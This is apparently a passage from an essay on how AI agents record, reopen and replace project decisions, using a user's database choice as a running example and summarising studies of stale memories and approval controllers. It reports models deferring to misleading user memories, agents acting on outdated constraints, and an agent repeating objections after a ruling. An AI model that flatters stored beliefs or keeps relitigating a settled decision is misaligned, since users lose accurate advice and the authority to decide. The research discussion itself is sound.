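Of the grounds for reopening a decision, new evidence is the hardest to judge. Maya gave no reason for choosing B, so the agent can't check whether her reason still holds. A workable test is to reopen the decision only if the evidence contradicts what she was told or is something she couldn't have known, and is important enough that she could plausibly choose differently. Ten times as much data passes this test, but a blog post complaining about B probably doesn't.

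If the agent doubts the record, it should ask Maya what she decided, not what she wants now. She can answer "Did you choose B?" in one word, while "Which database should I use?" may lead her to repeat the whole comparison.

An agent can also be too slow to raise evidence against a principal's view. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a natural-sounding but misleading memory of the user to factual questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three models they tested, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the misleading memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. These memories contained beliefs and habits, not rulings, but an agent that remembers Maya as preferring B could plausibly play down the quote in a similar way, even though her ruling on which database the service will use doesn't settle what B costs.

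### Raising a concern and then respecting the decision

Sometimes the agent has no new reason to reopen the decision and just thinks Maya is wrong. Anthropic's norm for Claude is to voice the concern and still respect the user's wishes. For Maya's project, that suggests objecting once and then doing the migration properly. An agent that repeats the objection at every later step hardly respects her decision, even if it follows her instruction.

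Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between guiding a model with clear rules and cultivating its judgement. An agent needs both when deciding whether to reopen a decision. A rule is enough for comparing a quote with a $5,000 threshold, but the agent needs judgement to decide whether new evidence is material, and a log entry can't fully replace that judgement.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher one. The agent's own objection to B has no place in that ranking because it isn't an instruction. Following the spirit of an instruction also supports treating the $6,200 quote as meeting Maya's condition before any bill arrives.

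The chain distinguishes between OpenAI, developers and users, so, like Anthropic's ranking of principals, it doesn't put Maya above Tom. The project still needs its own record of who decides. The chain also describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document.

### Tying an approval to the facts behind it

An agent can't report a change it hasn't noticed. The quote for B, for example, might arrive by email while the agent is working on the login page. Bhadane and colleagues propose software that watches for such changes. In their example, an agent at an insurance company is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. A system that checks only whether an approval exists would still pay the claim, because the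 approval is on file.

Their controller stores each approval together with the facts, rules and authority it depended on. If any of these changes, the controller cancels the permission to act and evaluates the action again. Immediately before the payment, it also checks that the permission is still valid. If the estimate falls back to $4,800, the old permission stays cancelled because the log still shows the earlier change.

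The researchers replayed 42 scripted cases without a live agent. In 15 of them, a later change invalidated an earlier approval. The controller detected all 15 and stopped 14 of the actions. The other action was already under way when the facts changed, so the system had to compensate for its effect afterwards. The researchers had designed the comparison system never to recheck an approval, so it detected none of the 15. The controller referred 14 of 43 proposed actions to people, while the comparison system referred 5.

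Five more cases tested how the controller responds to irrelevant events. In each, 10 to 20 unrelated events followed an approval, and every approval remained valid. A version that treated every change in the case as relevant ran 74 automatic re-checks and needlessly cancelled five permissions. The version that monitored only the facts each approval depended on ran no re-checks. Monitoring fewer facts didn't cause it to miss any invalid approvals in the main set, where both versions caught all 15.

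That result is less impressive than it looks, because Bhadane and colleagues wrote both the rules and the cases, so they knew which facts mattered. On a real project, if the list omitted a relevant fact, an outdated approval would stay in force. Software also did the 74 re-checks, and asking Maya 74 questions would be a much greater burden.

Another of their cases suggests recording her condition as the test "above $5,000" rather than as B's exact running cost. In that case, an amount changed but stayed within the same authority limit, and the controller still held the action for a repeat decision. If the log stored B's exact cost, a rise from $3,900 to $4,300 a month could trigger a check in the same way, even though it is still below $5,000.

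The controller's rule on authority would also be too strict for most project decisions. If Maya hands the project over to Tom, her decisions should stand until he changes them, and the log only needs to name him as the person to ask. Otherwise, every handover would reopen all the decisions already settled.

### When a later decision replaces the first

Suppose Maya sees the quote and switches to A. The log's entry for B is now out of date, and an agent that follows it will build on the wrong database. The precautions that helped her first decision survive compaction make this mistake more likely, because the old entry still has its labelled fields, its quotation from Maya and the word "final", and the instruction file that the harness reloads may also contain a copy of it.

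An agent could discover the change by checking the entry against its source, but it may not think to check an entry that looks settled. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested this with a scripted business problem:

1. The agent inherits six one-line memories, each linked to the record it came from. One memory warns that a targeted discount reduced customer retention and prohibits using it again.
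2. On day 68, a newer record withdraws the prohibition. The memory doesn't change.
3. On day 76, the agent chooses two memories to check. If it picks the one about the discount, it receives both the original record and the newer one.
4. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent has to choose what to do.

Six Claude and GPT models checked the source of the prohibition in 20.1% of episodes in the first run and 23.1% in a second run with new wording. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the same memory, the models checked the source in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes. Stating a firm limit apparently made the models less likely to check whether it still applied.

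In about three-quarters of the episodes where a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, the agents followed the outdated memory. They accepted the correction when they saw it. In the first run, they followed the newer record in all 32 episodes where they happened to check the right memory. In the 118 episodes where they didn't check it, they made the choice that the newer record supported only twice.

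Nakayashiki then kept the number of checks at two but used one on the outdated memory. The table shows how many decisions followed the current record.

| Test | Agent chose both checks | One check went to the outdated memory |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier, corrected version | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

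The forced check isn't a practical remedy, because Nakayashiki knew in advance which memory was out of date. In another test, a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the options worked just as well without identifying the outdated memory. It raised the number of decisions that followed the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. The test was favourable to the instruction, since only three of the six memories stated a limit and the agent could check two of them. Showing the date of the latest source record beside every memory made no clear difference.

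How often agents missed the outdated memory also varied a lot by model. Claude Sonnet 5 missed it in only 24% of episodes in the first run, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never missed it in the corrected supplier test. Agents that could check four of the six memories reached the right one 88.7% of the time, so a small log that an agent can check in full should cause less trouble than a long one. Nakayashiki wrote the outdated memory into every scenario, so the study doesn't show how often records go out of date in real projects.

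The safest approach for Maya's log is for whoever adds the new decision to mark the old one "replaced by decision 12" at the same time, rather than relying on the agent to check. That step also has to update any copy in an instruction file. Software should refuse a replacement that leaves the old entry marked as settled.

### How existing memory tools replace old entries

Many memory tools try to replace outdated entries automatically. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested how well this works using facts that change, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The statements arrive in date order, followed by a question about the current value. Ordinary search compares the question with each stored statement, and "Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" matches as well as "Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". It ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time on 468 real facts. For the same reason, a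 search for "the web service's database" could rank Maya's earlier ruling above her later one.

Murshed ran three existing tools and a reconstruction of a published method called ERASE on 150 of these facts. A small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, managed the memories and then answered questions using the five memories that each tool returned.

| System | What happens to the old entry | Correct answers |
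|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | It stays | 57.3% |
| Mem0, newer release | It stays, because the tool only adds entries | 62.7% |
| Mem0, older release | A model may update or delete it | 72.0% |
| Graphiti | A model marks it invalid, but the default search still returns it | 59.3% |
| LangMem | A model may rewrite it | 83.3% |
| ERASE | A model keeps, rewrites or deletes it | 86.7% |

Graphiti detected most of the replacements, and its score rose to 89.3% when Murshed ranked its valid entries first. Marking an entry as replaced isn't enough if the search doesn't use the mark. ERASE's model, by contrast, deleted some facts that the new statement didn't concern, and for 13.3% of the facts, no version appeared in the results. A larger model reduced that share to 1.3% and raised the share of correct answers to 98.0%.

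Murshed also added a wrapper that doesn't use a language model. It identifies the person or organisation the question concerns, groups the returned memories about them, and keeps the newest. This raised the older Mem0 release by 18.0 points, to 90.0%, and the newer one by 36.7 points, to 99.3%. The newer release gained more because it had kept every version, so the current one was always available.

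In this test the facts arrived in the order they became true, so the newest statement was always the current one. For this reason Murshed warns against reading 99.3% as a measure of accuracy. A decision log wouldn't guarantee that order. On Maya's project, the newest message about the database might be Tom writing, "I still think we should have gone with B." If the wrapper treated that message as current, Tom could overturn Maya's ruling without intending to. A wrapper for decisions would have to ignore anything not settled by someone with authority.

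It would also have to recognise when two entries answer the same question. Every system in the table did worse when later statements used a shortened name, and a team might well call the same thing "the web service's database" one week and "the main store" the next. Treating answers to different questions as answers to the same one can be worse. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes a memory system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, where a passing cold then replaced it. In the same way, a decision to use a lightweight database for testing could replace Maya's decision about the service's database.

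A log that numbers its decisions avoids this guesswork if somebody fills in the field for replacements. Agents rarely did so in Malo and Qiu's projects, so the software should prompt for it whenever a new entry's title is similar to an old one's.

### Showing or hiding the replaced decision

Once the log records that decision A has replaced decision B, the harness has to either show the agent B or leave it out. Murshed has good evidence that showing old entries can do harm. Two methods returned the same statement first for each of the 468 questions, and that statement was current 98.9% of the time. But one of the methods also returned outdated versions below it. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the outdated versions and only 32.7% with them. For GLM-4.6, a larger model, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%.

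Adding the year to each statement removed almost all of the harm. Qwen2.5-14B then scored 98.3% with or without the old versions, and GLM-4.6 scored 97.2% without them and 95.7% with them. The models had evidently struggled because nothing showed which version was current. A replaced decision with a clear date and status should therefore be fairly safe to show, although these tests used short factual statements and direct questions. Neither model is among the strongest current ones, which might handle undated statements better.

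Spencer compared two ways of keeping history, using invented chats and emails for fictional users. One stored each version as a separate entry with its own dates. The other kept one current entry that included a sentence describing the earlier value. The model correctly answered 72 of 81 questions about past values with the separate versions, and 79 with the single entry. Spencer says the separate versions scored lower because they put outdated values back in front of the model.

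This result is weak evidence for hiding history, because both methods showed the history. The difference was also only seven answers, from 27 questions asked three times each, and the questions were about the past rather than what to do now. The result does support putting the history inside the current entry.

Leaving the old decision out can also cause problems. If A turns out to be slow, an agent that doesn't know B's history may recommend B as a new idea. Or it may find half-finished migration code for B in the project and conclude that the migration is still under way. In both cases, Maya has to explain again why she dropped B.

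The new entry can prevent this with a single line of history:

```
DECISION 12: Database for the web service
STATUS: settled
CHOICE: database A
DECIDED BY: Maya (message 212)
REPLACES: decision 7, database B. Maya dropped B
  when its running costs reached $6,200 a month.
REOPEN IF: Maya set no condition
```

If a later summary cuts the history, "database A" is still the right choice. With two separate entries, a summary could keep the wrong one. The full text of decision 7 should stay in storage so that people can check what Maya originally said, though the agent rarely needs it. Murshed makes the related point that tools that overwrite old entries are unsuitable where the history is itself the record, since nobody can undo a mistaken replacement.

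The last line of the entry matters because the $5,000 limit was part of decision 7, and the agent shouldn't assume it also applies to A. If Maya had instead kept B and raised the limit to $7,000, the new entry would have to restate the whole decision. If it gave only the new limit, the agent would have to combine two entries to understand her ruling, and a summary might keep only one of them.

### Telling a wrong decision from a changed rule

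When a decision conflicts with a current rule, an agent should check which came first before concluding that the decision was a mistake. Getting this wrong could be unfair to the decider and send people looking for the wrong problem. Suppose the company starts requiring all customer data to stay in Europe, and B isn't available there. If Maya chose B a month before the rule existed, she didn't break it, and the agent should tell her about the new rule. If she chose B a month after, somebody may have overlooked the rule, and other decisions from that period could have the same fault.

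A log can separate these cases only if it also keeps old versions of the rules. *Quipu* stores every rule with the dates on which it applied. In a scripted test, software approved 50 entries, and somebody then replaced one of the rules behind those approvals. When the researcher re-ran the decisions, all 50 approvals were correct under the data and rule in force at the time of approval, but failed under the later rule. A system that had kept only the latest rule would have wrongly reported all 50 as mistakes.

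The same test included six refusals. The software had discarded the refused entries, so it could confirm only which rules had applied and couldn't repeat the decisions. This is a reason to keep the text of a rejected proposal in the log, not just a record of the rejection.

The test is only partly comparable to Maya's ruling. It was a single scripted run, and its rules were database queries that software could repeat exactly. Maya chose B partly on her own judgement, which nobody can re-run. For a decision like hers, the log can show which rules applied and what she had been told, but people would have to judge from that whether she chose well.
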